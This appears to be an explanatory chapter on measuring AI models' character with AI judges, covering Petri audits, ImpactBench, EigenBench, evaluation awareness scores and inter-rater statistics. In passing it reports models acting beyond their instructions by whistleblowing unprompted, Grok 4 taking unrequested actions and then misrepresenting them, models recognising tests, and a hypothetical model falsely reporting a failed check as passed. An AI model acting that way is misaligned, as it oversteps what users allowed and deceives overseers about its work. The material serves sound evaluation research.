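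*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, splits conduct up much further. It turns ideas from experts and 26 existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each of which pairs an observable behaviour with a polarity, meaning whether the behaviour is good or bad for the user. A judge can check whether a model did a particular thing more easily than it can decide how caring the model is. Scoring good and bad behaviour separately also revealed a difference that one combined score would have blurred. The best and worst of ten models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in showing helpful behaviour. However, 809 narrow metrics don't describe a model's character until somebody decides how to group and weight them.

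A rubric can also combine two things that a reader would want to know separately. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the long report on capabilities and safety that the developer publishes with the model) scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's definition, which requires the model to internally treat the situation as a test and let this shape "a substantive choice". Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness affects nothing the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean that it affects a concrete choice. A model that recognized every test but never let this affect its choices would therefore never reach 6. It is sensible to measure awareness that affects choices, but the score is not the share of tests that the model recognized, and cheema complains that the card's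 wording makes it easy to confuse the two.

### Getting the transcripts

An evaluator can sample transcripts from real use or stage new ones. Real transcripts show what clients encounter, but forty of them may include no case where deference conflicts with good bookkeeping. Petri stages such cases using three models: the *target*, which is the model being tested; an *auditor*, which plays everyone the target interacts with; and a *judge*.

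The process starts with a seed, a plain-language paragraph describing a situation to explore. One built-in seed tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent the user, write the target's system prompt and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns by default. It can make up tools for the target and fake their results, so the target may appear to search a mailbox that doesn't exist. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, which Meridian Labs says it does when the target pushes back.

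Rollback helps an auditor find faults, but it changes what the score describes. The auditor can return to message 2 and test which phrasing makes the model give way, which a café owner can't do. If the auditor keeps the attempt that worked, the transcript shows how the model behaves when a tester gets several tries. That may be much worse than how it behaves with ordinary clients.

The choice of situation can change a score more than the choice of model does. Anthropic tested this in the first release of Petri with whistleblowing, which it defined as reporting evidence of wrongdoing without being instructed to. The target model worked as an agent in a fictional organization and found the evidence deep in the files while doing a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about .8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-5 about .25. When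 the researchers removed the instructions that gave the model freedom to act on its own, GPT-5's score fell below .05. Scores also fell, by smaller and more varied amounts, when the organization's leaders were not complicit. Models sometimes tried to report companies for clearly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, so a high score is poor evidence of a principled character. Anthropic suggests the models were partly following familiar story patterns.

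This experiment is the best argument for staged transcripts, because an evaluator with logs from only one company would have seen only one of these conditions and might have mistaken the result for the model's general disposition.

### What the judge is asked, and what it sees

In the deference example, the judge gave an absolute score by comparing one transcript with a written scale, without reference to other models. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the one that shows more of the trait. With this method, no one has to define what a score of 4 means, and a judge's tendency to give high scores doesn't affect the result.

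*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit based on pairwise comparison. Its motivation is that some traits people want in a model, such as how polite or casual it should be, are hard to specify in advance. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, captures these preferences only implicitly, so a win could mean that users liked the facts, the warmth or the emoji. The toolkit builds on Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers written principles that would explain people's choices. For each pair of answers, an AI judge votes on which one shows more of each trait.

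Researchers can compare those votes with the users' choices to learn which traits people reward. They can also compare the votes with which model wrote which answer to get a profile of the model. For these profiles, the toolkit compares more than two dozen models with a single reference model, a version of GPT-4o.

Comparing ten models with each other takes 45 pairings, but using one of them as a fixed reference for the rest takes only nine. Every result is then relative to the reference. If the reference is GPT-4o and it flatters its users, a model that flatters them less may still flatter them too much. A judge may also favour the answer it reads first. Evaluators can ask each question twice with the answers swapped and keep only the votes that agree, but this doubles the number of judgments and throws out many close calls.

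Pairwise comparison also suits single answers much better than long conversations. If a different bookkeeping model had replied to the café owner, message 3 would have been different, and by message 10 the two models would have been facing different tests. A judge could still say which model was more deferential, but part of the difference would come from what the owner said. Petri's judge gives absolute scores, perhaps partly for this reason.

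The evaluator must also decide whether to ask about one trait or many in each call (one request to the judge). Asking about one trait keeps the judge focused on one rubric and makes it harder for a general impression to affect every score, but the judge has to reread the transcript for each trait. With 38 dimensions, 1,086 readings would become 41,268. Feedback Forensics has its judge vote on 40 traits at once for each pair of answers, which is less of a problem when the text is short. ImpactBench has 48,540 conversations for 809 metrics and ten models, which works out to six conversations per metric for each model.

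Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the judge may not see it. Suppose the bookkeeping model had written in its reasoning before message 4 that the oven was certainly equipment but that another objection would annoy the client. The deference score would stay at 4, but the candour score should drop, because the model knowingly told the client something false when it had seemed honestly confused. A judge that can't see the reasoning often has to guess when scoring traits that depend on what the model knew.

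There are still reasons to withhold a model's reasoning from the judge. Some developers don't publish their models' full reasoning, so in a comparison across companies, the judge would see more to criticize in models whose developers do. The reasoning can also omit what actually led to the model's action. And a judge may mark a model down for considering an option that it rejected, even though rejecting it would count as conscience in a person.

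Anthropic's score for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 draws on more than the model's written reasoning. Before the judge scores each transcript, an investigator reviews it with interpretability tools, which pick up signs of what a model is representing internally. These signs may well be better evidence of what the model recognized. But a client sees none of them, so the score is no longer an observer rating in the ordinary sense. In Funder's terms, the evidence is *available* to Anthropic but not to anyone outside.

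### How Petri arrives at 1,086 scores

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the January update, added 70 new seeds to the original 111, for a total of 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once with every target, which made 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each judged every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target on each dimension. Each score ran from 0 to 1, and the published result for a dimension is the average, with a 95 percent confidence interval. (Inspect Petri now uses a scale from 1 to 10 and requires a written justification that cites specific messages.)

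Using two auditors and three judges limits the effect of any one auditor's or judge's habits. Having several judges matters because Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and a target, so it scored itself. But the 1,086 scores are far from independent, because each transcript has three scores and each of the 181 seed situations has six. A fourth judge would add 362 scores but no new behaviour. Many of the situations are also irrelevant to any given trait.

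This last fact is why Anthropic says that the scores are meaningful mainly in relation to other models' scores. Suppose that only 10 of the 181 seeds give a model a chance to deceive a user, and that a thoroughly deceptive model scores 1 on each of them and 0 on the rest. Its average is 10/181, or about .055, which looks harmless. If someone adds ten more seeds of the same kind, the average rises to 20/191, or about .105, though the model hasn't changed. In the first Petri results, no model scored above about .08 for deceiving users or .04 for sycophancy. A sycophancy score of .04 doesn't mean that a model is sycophantic 4 percent of the time, or even that it is rarely sycophantic.

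Because every model gets the same seeds, comparing models removes much of this problem, but not all of it. Suppose one model deceives users in ten business scenarios and another in eight medical ones. The first looks worse, but adding ten more medical scenarios could make the second look worse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that their ranking of models shifted with the choice of benchmarks, the age of the simulated users and the weights on each metric. A Petri score can therefore show only that one model did worse than another on a particular mix of seeds. If the gap is large and persists when the mix changes, it probably reflects a difference between the models.

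For this run, Anthropic left extended reasoning, or "thinking", off in its own and OpenAI's models, hoping to draw out more varied behaviour. The scores therefore describe how those models behave without thinking, although many users have it on.

### Character in Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic runs a larger audit of this kind on its new models and reports the results in their system cards. One card groups the main results under six headings. Four cover misconduct: harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusal to cooperate, misleading users, and concerning acts the model takes on its own initiative. The fifth covers character traits, and the sixth covers behaviour that affects how far the assessment can be relied on. The card therefore scores character separately from safety, although a tendency to mislead users is as much a trait as anything under the character heading.

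The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, used about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions and scored around 30 dimensions from 1 to 10. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of the system card, character traits were broadly stronger than in earlier models, with significantly more support for user autonomy and the lowest self-serving bias yet. On dimensions where lower is better, the model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception.

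These statements, too, mostly compare one model with another. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise calls that model a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour compared with an earlier Opus model. This is the right comparison for a company that wants to know whether its latest training made a model worse. It is less useful for judging whether a model supports users' autonomy enough, because each model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short.

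The lowest possible score is 1, so an average of 1.03 means that, on average, the model complied with deception hardly at all. But over 2,300 sessions, that average could come from about seventy sessions that scored 2 or from eight that scored 10, with the rest scoring 1. Seventy slight lapses would support a very different conclusion about the model's character than eight flagrant ones.

The problem is worse for traits like deference, where the best score is in the middle. A bookkeeping model that overrides its clients in half its sessions and complies without objecting in the other half averages 3, the same as a model that objects and then respects the client's decision in every session.

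Evaluators can keep an average from hiding serious cases by also publishing how many sessions received each score, or the share at or above a threshold. For evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. It was 43 percent, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A threshold share still counts a 6 and a 10 the same way.

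### Long transcripts and rare acts

Suppose the bookkeeping model seriously misleads a client in one session out of every 200. If *p* is the chance of this in any session, an evaluator who reads *n* sessions has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing at least one case. For forty sessions, that chance is about 18 percent, so the evaluator will probably see none. For 362, the number of transcripts in a Petri run, it is about 84 percent, provided that the sessions give the model the same opportunities to mislead clients as real work does.

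A single score for a long session can hide a rare but serious lapse. In a bookkeeping job with hundreds of messages and tool calls, a model might report its work honestly ninety-nine times and once say that a failed check has passed. A judge asked to rate the session's overall candor could defend a 4 out of 5, since nearly everything in it was candid, but a client would care much more about the one false report. The rubric has to specify whether to score the typical conduct or the worst act, and many rubrics don't.

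The judge must also find the relevant act in the transcript, which can be hard. When Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more realistic, it moved the opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Some targets missed them, despite being capable language models. The judge is also a language model and reads the same mundane material, so it may overlook what a target did late in a long transcript.

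Cutting the transcript into excerpts makes each piece easier to read closely, but some behavior can only be recognized by comparing two distant messages. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts behind Grok 4's high score for deceiving users, they found that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and later misrepresented them when the user asked. A judge that saw only the later excerpt would find a clear and courteous answer, and would need the earlier tool call to know it was false.

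An AI judge can score a long transcript in two steps. It first reads the transcript piece by piece and only notes what might matter, with message numbers: what the model did, what it claimed to have done, and where it changed its mind. A second call then scores the trait from the collected notes, and can compare a claim in message 212 with a tool call in message 31. This depends on the judge recognizing in the first step that a tool call that seems routine might matter later.

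If the judge scores every piece of a transcript separately and keeps the worst score, long transcripts look worse merely because they are long. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 1 percent of pieces, a blameless session split into thirty pieces has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 1 percent for a session in one piece. A model that does long jobs would then score as less honest than one that answers single questions, even if neither had ever misled anyone. The evaluator can correct for this by comparing only transcripts of similar length, or by having a person check each alarm against the cited messages. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts as well as tracking scores. For rare acts, reading is probably more valuable, since eight flagrant sessions out of 2,300 are few enough to read in full.

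## Can AI systems rate one another as acquaintances or peers?

An AI judge that reads forty of the bookkeeping model's logs rates it as a stranger would. Researchers have also had AI systems rate a target as acquaintances, after several conversations with it, and as peers, in a group where every model rates the others. The acquaintances are fairly good at recovering a personality that someone wrote into the target's instructions, and the peers produce fairly stable rankings. It is much less clear whether either would accurately rate a model with no assigned personality.

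### Fifteen acquaintances for each character

Huang and Hadfi had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with a strength from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. They turned each strength into three adjectives and put all fifteen into the character's instructions. For example, a character with an extraversion of 2 might be described as "timid", "silent" and "unsociable".

GPT-4o also played the observers, who had no assigned personality, and invented a specific relationship for each observer and subject, such as mentor or cousin. After five conversations with the subject, each observer rated 50 statements about it from 1 to 5, and the subject rated itself on the same statements. The study used fifteen observers per subject and 7,500 conversations in total, at a cost of about $2.90 per subject.

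The observers never saw the adjectives. As a further check, Huang and Hadfi paid two people per subject to read five dialogues and fill in the same questionnaire, for 16 subjects. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores.

| Trait | Self-rating and assigned trait | Observers and assigned trait | Self-rating and human raters | Observers and human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
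| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The nearly perfect first column means little, because the subjects still had the adjectives in their instructions when they filled in the questionnaire. The observers saw only the subjects' conduct, so their .84 to .86 on four traits is more impressive.

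In the human columns, the correlations are higher for observers on three traits and slightly higher for self-ratings on the other two. With 16 subjects, though, a correlation of .48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about .8. In absolute terms, observers' scores were closer than self-ratings to the human scores on all five traits, including when Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 replaced GPT-4o. For agreeableness, GPT-4o's observer scores differed from the human scores by about half a point on average, and its self-ratings by 1.2 points.

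Averaging ratings from more observers brought them closer to the assigned traits, but the gain levelled off at about five to seven observers. For openness, extra observers hardly helped. Huang and Hadfi wrote in their preprint that averaging five to seven observers reduces systematic biases. They were right to drop this claim from the published abstract, because fifteen copies of GPT-4o will all repeat any systematic mistake GPT-4o makes.

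### A disagreeable character who apologizes

Observers rated the subjects 0.91 points more agreeable than the subjects rated themselves, a gap of more than one standard deviation. In people, the corresponding gaps are below 0.3 standard deviations for every trait. Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as users want, biased the self-ratings.

An example from the study suggests a different explanation. A character called Ethan was given the lowest possible agreeableness. When his mentor Jacob asked how to divide a project's resources, Ethan replied that he wasn't great at this kind of thing, suggested splitting them evenly and apologized for not being more help. He rated his agreeableness 1.7, while his fifteen observers gave him an average of 3.0. Judging by this dialogue, the observers were closer. Ethan's self-rating matched his instructions, but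 the model's training had probably softened his behaviour, since a model trained to be pleasant may be bad at playing unpleasant people.

Jacob also made it easy for Ethan by telling him he had no need to apologize and thanking him for his honesty. In Funder's terms, such a partner gives a disagreeable character few chances to do anything *relevant*. Unlike a reader of logs, an acquaintance influences the behavior it judges. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) avoids this influence by having a Claude Sonnet 5 judge rate 36 texts written in character, without knowing the personality behind each one.

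Observers playing colleagues rated subjects as slightly more conscientious than those playing friends or relatives did. They may have judged the same behavior differently, or the subjects may have behaved more conscientiously with colleagues, since their instructions named the relationship. Each observer had its own conversations, so the average ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

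A bigger difficulty is that GPT-4o produced both the subjects' dialogue and the observers' ratings. The observers could therefore recover "timid" from a stereotype of timid speech specific to that model. The human ratings mostly rule this out for extraversion and agreeableness, where people reading the dialogues ranked the subjects much as the observers did. They don't settle the question for openness and neuroticism, partly because the human raters didn't agree well with each other either (.31 and .45). A better test would have one developer's model rate characters played by another developer's model.

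Even that test would be easier than rating ordinary assistants, because the assigned strengths ran from 1 to 6. Telling a 1 from a 6 is much easier than telling apart two assistants that have both learned to be polite.

### When the self-rating stays put and the behaviour drifts

Huang and Hadfi's observers gave their ratings only once, at the end. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tracked ratings throughout a conversation. They had seven models play people with strong, moderate or few symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder). Clinicians have a questionnaire for ADHD with matching forms for the patient and an observer, and the 12 items used in the study give a score from 0 to 36.

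A neutral partner, instructed only to listen and ask simple questions, kept each model talking about its working day for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated itself, and three AI judges who hadn't seen its instructions rated everything it had said so far. The table shows the averages from 1,370 conversations.

| Character | Self-rating, turn 6 | Self-rating, turn 18 | Judges, turn 6 | Judges, turn 18 |
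|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None assigned | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-ratings barely changed, while the judges' ratings of the strong and moderate symptoms fell. The steady self-ratings aren't surprising, since the models had access to their instructions each time. The size of the drop in the judges' ratings varied a lot between models. For the strong character, it was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

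The character's behaviour may have drifted further in the late turns than the table shows, because the judges' last score also covered the early turns. If the judges weighted all turns equally, the strong character would score about 11.4 on the final six turns alone.

But the characters may not have drifted this much, or at all. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms were less likely to show, that the neutral partner gave the models little to react to, and that AI judges may read longer texts differently. The judges did agree less as the conversations grew longer, with reliability falling from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. Five psychologists' average ratings closely matched the AI judges' (.95), but the psychologists rated 20 single-answer narratives, not the long conversations in which the decline appeared.

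Such a drift would hardly affect correlations like Huang and Hadfi's, because at turn 18 the judges still ranked the strong character above the moderate one and the moderate one above the mild one.

The bottom row, for models with no assigned character, is the most relevant to an ordinary assistant. These models rated themselves nearly as high as those playing moderate ADHD, though the judges saw almost no symptoms. At turn 6, the self-ratings and judges' ratings differ by 13.5 points, a wider gap than for any assigned character. Much of this gap may arise because models' questionnaire scores cluster near the middle of the scale, as Meyer and colleagues found. Self-ratings look most trustworthy when the instructions already supply the answer and a rating is unnecessary.

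### Separating the rater from the target

If one model gives another a high score for candour, the rated model may be candid, or the rater may be generous to everyone. Psychologists separate these possibilities with the Social Relations Model, which, according to Kenny (2021), he and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = grand mean + rater effect + target effect + relationship effect

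The grand mean is the average of all the ratings in the group. The rater effect is how generously this rater scores targets in general, and the target effect is how highly raters generally rate this target. The relationship effect is whatever remains, such as one model's tendency to rate another especially highly.

Suppose that models A, B and C rate one another's candour from 1 to 10.

| Rater | A as target | B as target | C as target | Average given |
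|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| B | 8 | – | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| Average received | 6 | 6 | 6 | |

All three received an average of 6, so they look equally candid. But A is a generous rater, C is a harsh one, and no model rates itself. Harsh C drags down A's average, and A's own generosity never raises it. C has the opposite luck. The blank diagonal therefore makes plain averages misleading, and Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, uses special formulas to correct for it. For a group of three, the correction comes to:

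- target effect = 4/3 × average received + 2/3 × average given − 2 × grand mean
- rater effect = 4/3 × average given + 2/3 × average received − 2 × grand mean

The target effects are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and the rater effects are +2, 0 and −2. A's score of 8 for C is therefore 6 + 2 − 1 + 1. The final 1 is the relationship effect, meaning that A rates C one point higher than expected from A's generosity and C's general standing.

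That point could also be due to chance. *Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) explains that a single rating can't separate a relationship effect from random error, so researchers have to measure again. This is tedious with people but easy with models, since an evaluator can give A another forty of C's transcripts. The analysis also needs more raters. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) requires at least four per group, and with only three, all the relationship effects are necessarily the same size.

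Rater effects seem to be common among AI judges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judges agreed poorly even on identical answers, apparently because they used the five-point scale differently. Showing them what other agents had said also raised some judges' ratings of the same answer and lowered others'.

Huang and Hadfi's design can't isolate these effects, because each observer rated only one subject. If GPT-4o rates agreeableness generously whenever it plays an observer, that bias is part of the grand mean and could account for some of the 0.91-point gap. It is less likely to be the main explanation, because human raters' agreeableness scores were much closer to the observers' than to the subjects' own.

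### How EigenBench turns votes into scores

A generous rater and a harsh one can still agree on which of two answers is kinder. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, build a ranking out of such choices. They start with a group of models, a set of questions and a "constitution", which here means a list of criteria for some value, such as kindness. The method has six steps:

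1. Two models answer the same question, usually one from Reddit's AskReddit forum. They don't know the criteria, or that anyone will judge them.
2. Another model, which doesn't know who wrote the answers, comments on each one and then picks the better answer on each criterion or declares a tie. It compares them in both orders, and if it contradicts itself, the result counts as a tie.
3. A statistical model converts the choices into strengths. If judge *i* sees strengths *s_ij* and *s_ik* in models *j* and *k*, then, ties aside, it prefers *j* with probability *s_ij* / (*s_ij* + *s_ik*). Each strength depends on the answering model's "disposition" and the judge's "lens", which represents what that judge pays attention to.
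4. The strengths yield a trust matrix, *T*. Row *i* gives the chance that judge *i* would pick each model's answer as the best in the whole group, so every row adds up to 1.
5. Each model's score is the average trust it receives, weighted by the judges' own scores: *t_j* = Σ *t_i* *T_ij*.
6. To make the scores easier to read, the researchers convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, as 1500 + 400 log₁₀(*N* *t_j*), where *N* is the number of models. A model with exactly an equal share gets 1500.

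Step 5 looks circular, since nobody can compute the scores without already having the weights. The way out is to start with equal weights and repeat the calculation until the scores stop changing. Mathematicians call the result the left eigenvector of *T*, hence the name. Here is an invented trust matrix for three models:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .6 | .3 | .1 |
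| B | .5 | .4 | .1 |
| C | .1 | .2 | .7 |

With equal weights, A scores .40 and B and C tie at .30, though most of C's score comes from its own vote. Using those scores to weight the judges' votes gives A .42, B .30 and C .28. With repeated reweighting, the scores settle at .444, .306 and .250, or 1550, 1485 and 1450 on the Elo scale. B finishes ahead of C because A, whose vote carries the most weight, rates B above C.

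Chang and colleagues ran the method on eight models, with about 30,000 comparisons per constitution. For kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick lowest at 1435. The models' self-ratings predicted these rankings poorly. Grok 4 rated its own kindness 7 out of 7 but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest self-rating of the eight but ranked third.

The method also detected a deliberate change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a constitution for being loving, the lowest of six models, but a version fine-tuned on that constitution scored 1573.

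### How much belongs to the model?

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's disposition persists when its instructions change. They combined five models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate), and all 25 combinations judged one another on kindness. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

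The persona's share is inflated because Chang and colleagues averaged each model's five scores, counted only the differences between those averages as the model's share, and credited everything else to the persona. If Grok became much kinder under the empathetic prompt and GPT hardly changed, that difference would count toward the persona's share, although it depends just as much on the model.

The model's 21 percent share of the variance is also weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than it seems. If the 25 scores were random numbers, the model would still account for about 17 percent of the variance on average, because averages of random numbers differ a little. The real scores surely aren't random, and this chance level falls as the personas themselves have more effect on the scores. The model's share also depends on which personas are used, since five similar ones would increase it.

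### Are kinder models better judges of kindness?

EigenBench gives more weight to the judgments of high-scoring models because Chang and colleagues assume that a model that lives up to a value is also better at recognizing it in others. The idea goes back to Google's PageRank, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that other important pages link to, and to a blog post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the same reasoning to morality. Chang and colleagues concede that the assumption depends on the trait, and think it probably holds for kindness but may fail for plain speaking. A tactful model, for example, can recognize bluntness in others without being blunt itself.

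One study's best evidence comes from GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without access to the correct ones. The resulting ranking was strikingly close to the true one: matching them would take 12 swaps of adjacent models, out of a possible 105. However, the model the peers ranked first was really fourth, and they ranked the model that was really third eighth.

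Peer rating works for physics questions but doesn't carry over very well to kindness. Judging a physics answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one, so models that answer well also judge well. On a four-option question, the models that know the physics also agree on the right answer, while the others can split among three wrong ones. With kindness, a majority of models could share the same mistaken idea.

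Suppose that three of five models judge kindness by reassurance, the other two judge it by honesty, and each gives every like-minded model, itself included, four times as much trust as each of the others. With equal votes, the reassuring models would score about 1507 and the honest ones 1490. EigenBench's weighting changes these scores to 1516 and 1474. The weighting is meant to favour good judges, but here it more than doubles the reassuring models' lead because they are the majority, not because reassurance is kinder.

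Chang and colleagues tested a cruder version of this problem. They started with three ordinary personas on GPT 4.1 Mini and added up to five copies of another persona, which was told to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer answers that contained it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the original three kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. The copies didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that with firmer instructions they would dominate the ranking once they were a majority. Models that already share a taste, perhaps because they learned from similar data, could favor one another without an agreed word.

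A comparison with human judges suggests that these eight models don't have a strange idea of kindness. Seven people, including some of the researchers, each made about 400 judgments. Chang and colleagues report that the average distance between two people's trust scores (.3133) was about the same as between a person's and a model's (.3130). But their human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about .366, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Part of this difference is noise, since 400 judgments give only a rough picture of anyone's taste.

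Evaluators can also give human judges a fixed share of the vote that no majority of models can outvote, even if the models rate one another highly. Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, and found that the scores the models gave generally fell between those the two people gave. Someone still has to choose the people and decide how much their votes should count.

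## How far do raters agree, and what does agreement prove?

Evaluators usually justify using an AI judge by showing that its scores match those of other judges or of people. A close match shows that the raters are responding to something in the transcripts, but they may share a mistaken idea of, say, candour. The choice of statistic also matters, because two judges can show perfect agreement on one common measure and worse-than-chance agreement on another.

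### What the statistics count

Suppose two AI judges score four bookkeeping sessions for candour from 1 to 5. The first gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the sessions identically but give no session the same score.

| Statistic | What it treats as agreement | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | The same gaps between sessions, however generous each judge is | 1.00 |
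| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | The same scores, with small misses costing little | .77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores closer together than chance would bring them | .71 |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical scores, more often than by chance | −.23 |

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things rated. (Variance measures spread, using squared distances from the average.) Here the sessions contribute a variance of 1.67 and the judges' unequal severity contributes .50, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 / 2.17, or .77. The consistency ICC ignores severity, which is the only way these judges differ, so it is 1.00.

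*Cohen's kappa* compares how often two raters match exactly, *p_o*, with how often they would match by chance, *p_e*:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

If the two judges assigned their usual scores at random, they would match about 19 percent of the time. In fact they never match, so kappa is negative. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores, is .71.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − *D_o* / *D_e*. For numerical scores, *D_o* is the average squared difference between scores for the same session, and *D_e* is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. Here alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or .71. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is popular for large annotation projects.

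Correcting for chance matters most when the conduct is rare. If two judges each flag 5 sessions out of 100 as misleading, and only 2 of those sessions are the same, they agree on 94 of the 100. Two judges flagging 5 sessions each at random would agree on about 90, so chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is only .37. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for all 21 AI judges it tested.

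The difference in severity matters once there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, the first judge passes one of the four sessions and the second passes two.

Real judges differ in severity in the same way. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), 34 models read 12 profiles of invented students and rated how appealing each would be as a friend, from 1 to 7. The models agreed almost completely on the order, with a Kendall's *W* of .948 (a measure of shared ranking that runs from 0 to 1), but the harshest model's average rating was 3.87 and the most lenient's was 5.09. Each model was also very consistent across three runs, with an average ICC of .965.

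The near-perfect agreement on the ranking is largely due to how the profiles were written. Mahmud and colleagues wrote four to be attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. Judges who agreed on these three groups but ranked the profiles within each group at random would still reach a *W* of about .90. So the result shows that models can tell warmth from contempt, but it gives much less evidence about whether they can rank two fairly pleasant people.

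Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use. When 198 people and 14 of the models rated shortened versions of six of the profiles, the people's average ratings correlated about .98 with the models'. But the models rated the attractive profiles about half a point higher than people did, and the unattractive ones about half a point lower.

### What averaging can fix

One person's rating in that study was only moderately reliable, with an ICC of .557. The average of all 97 people who saw the same version had an ICC of .992. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this jump. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

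*k* *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If a single rater's reliability is .30, then 30 percent of the variance in ratings is common to all raters and 70 percent is each rater's own error. Averaging keeps the common part and divides the error variance by the number of raters. With five raters, the error variance falls to .14 and the reliability is .30 / .44, or about .68. With ten, the reliability is .30 / .37, or about .81. This fits Connelly and Ones's estimate that a typical trait needs ten human raters.

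Averaging more ratings improves reliability a lot at first, then only slightly. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports reliabilities of .49 to .55 for single human ratings, and averaging three such raters would raise this to .74 to .78. An evaluator can also run the same AI judge repeatedly, but this only removes the judge's inconsistency with itself, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the benefit faded after about 20 runs.

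### What averaging cannot fix

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything that raters have in common as the trait. Suppose that .40 of the variance in each AI judge's candour scores comes from candour, .30 from an error that all the judges share, such as a liking for apologies, and .30 from that judge's independent error. Any two judges' scores then correlate .70, because both sets of scores reflect candour and the shared error.

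With ten judges, the independent part falls to .03 and the other two stay the same. The average has a variance of .73, of which .70 is common to all the judges, so its reliability is .70 / .73, or about .96. But only .40 of the .73 is candour, so the correlation between the average and the trait is the square root of .40 / .73, or about .74.

| Judges | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the trait |
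|---|---|---|
| 1 | .70 | .63 |
| 3 | .88 | .71 |
| 10 | .96 | .74 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .76 |

If candour were the only thing the judges' ratings had in common, a reliability of .96 would mean the scores correlated about .98 with candour. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell whether the ratings also have something else in common.

A shared error this large is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of answers for which they already knew the better one, so they could see when judges went wrong together. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. If *ρ* is the average correlation between judges' errors, *n* judges carry as much information as this many independent ones:

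*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

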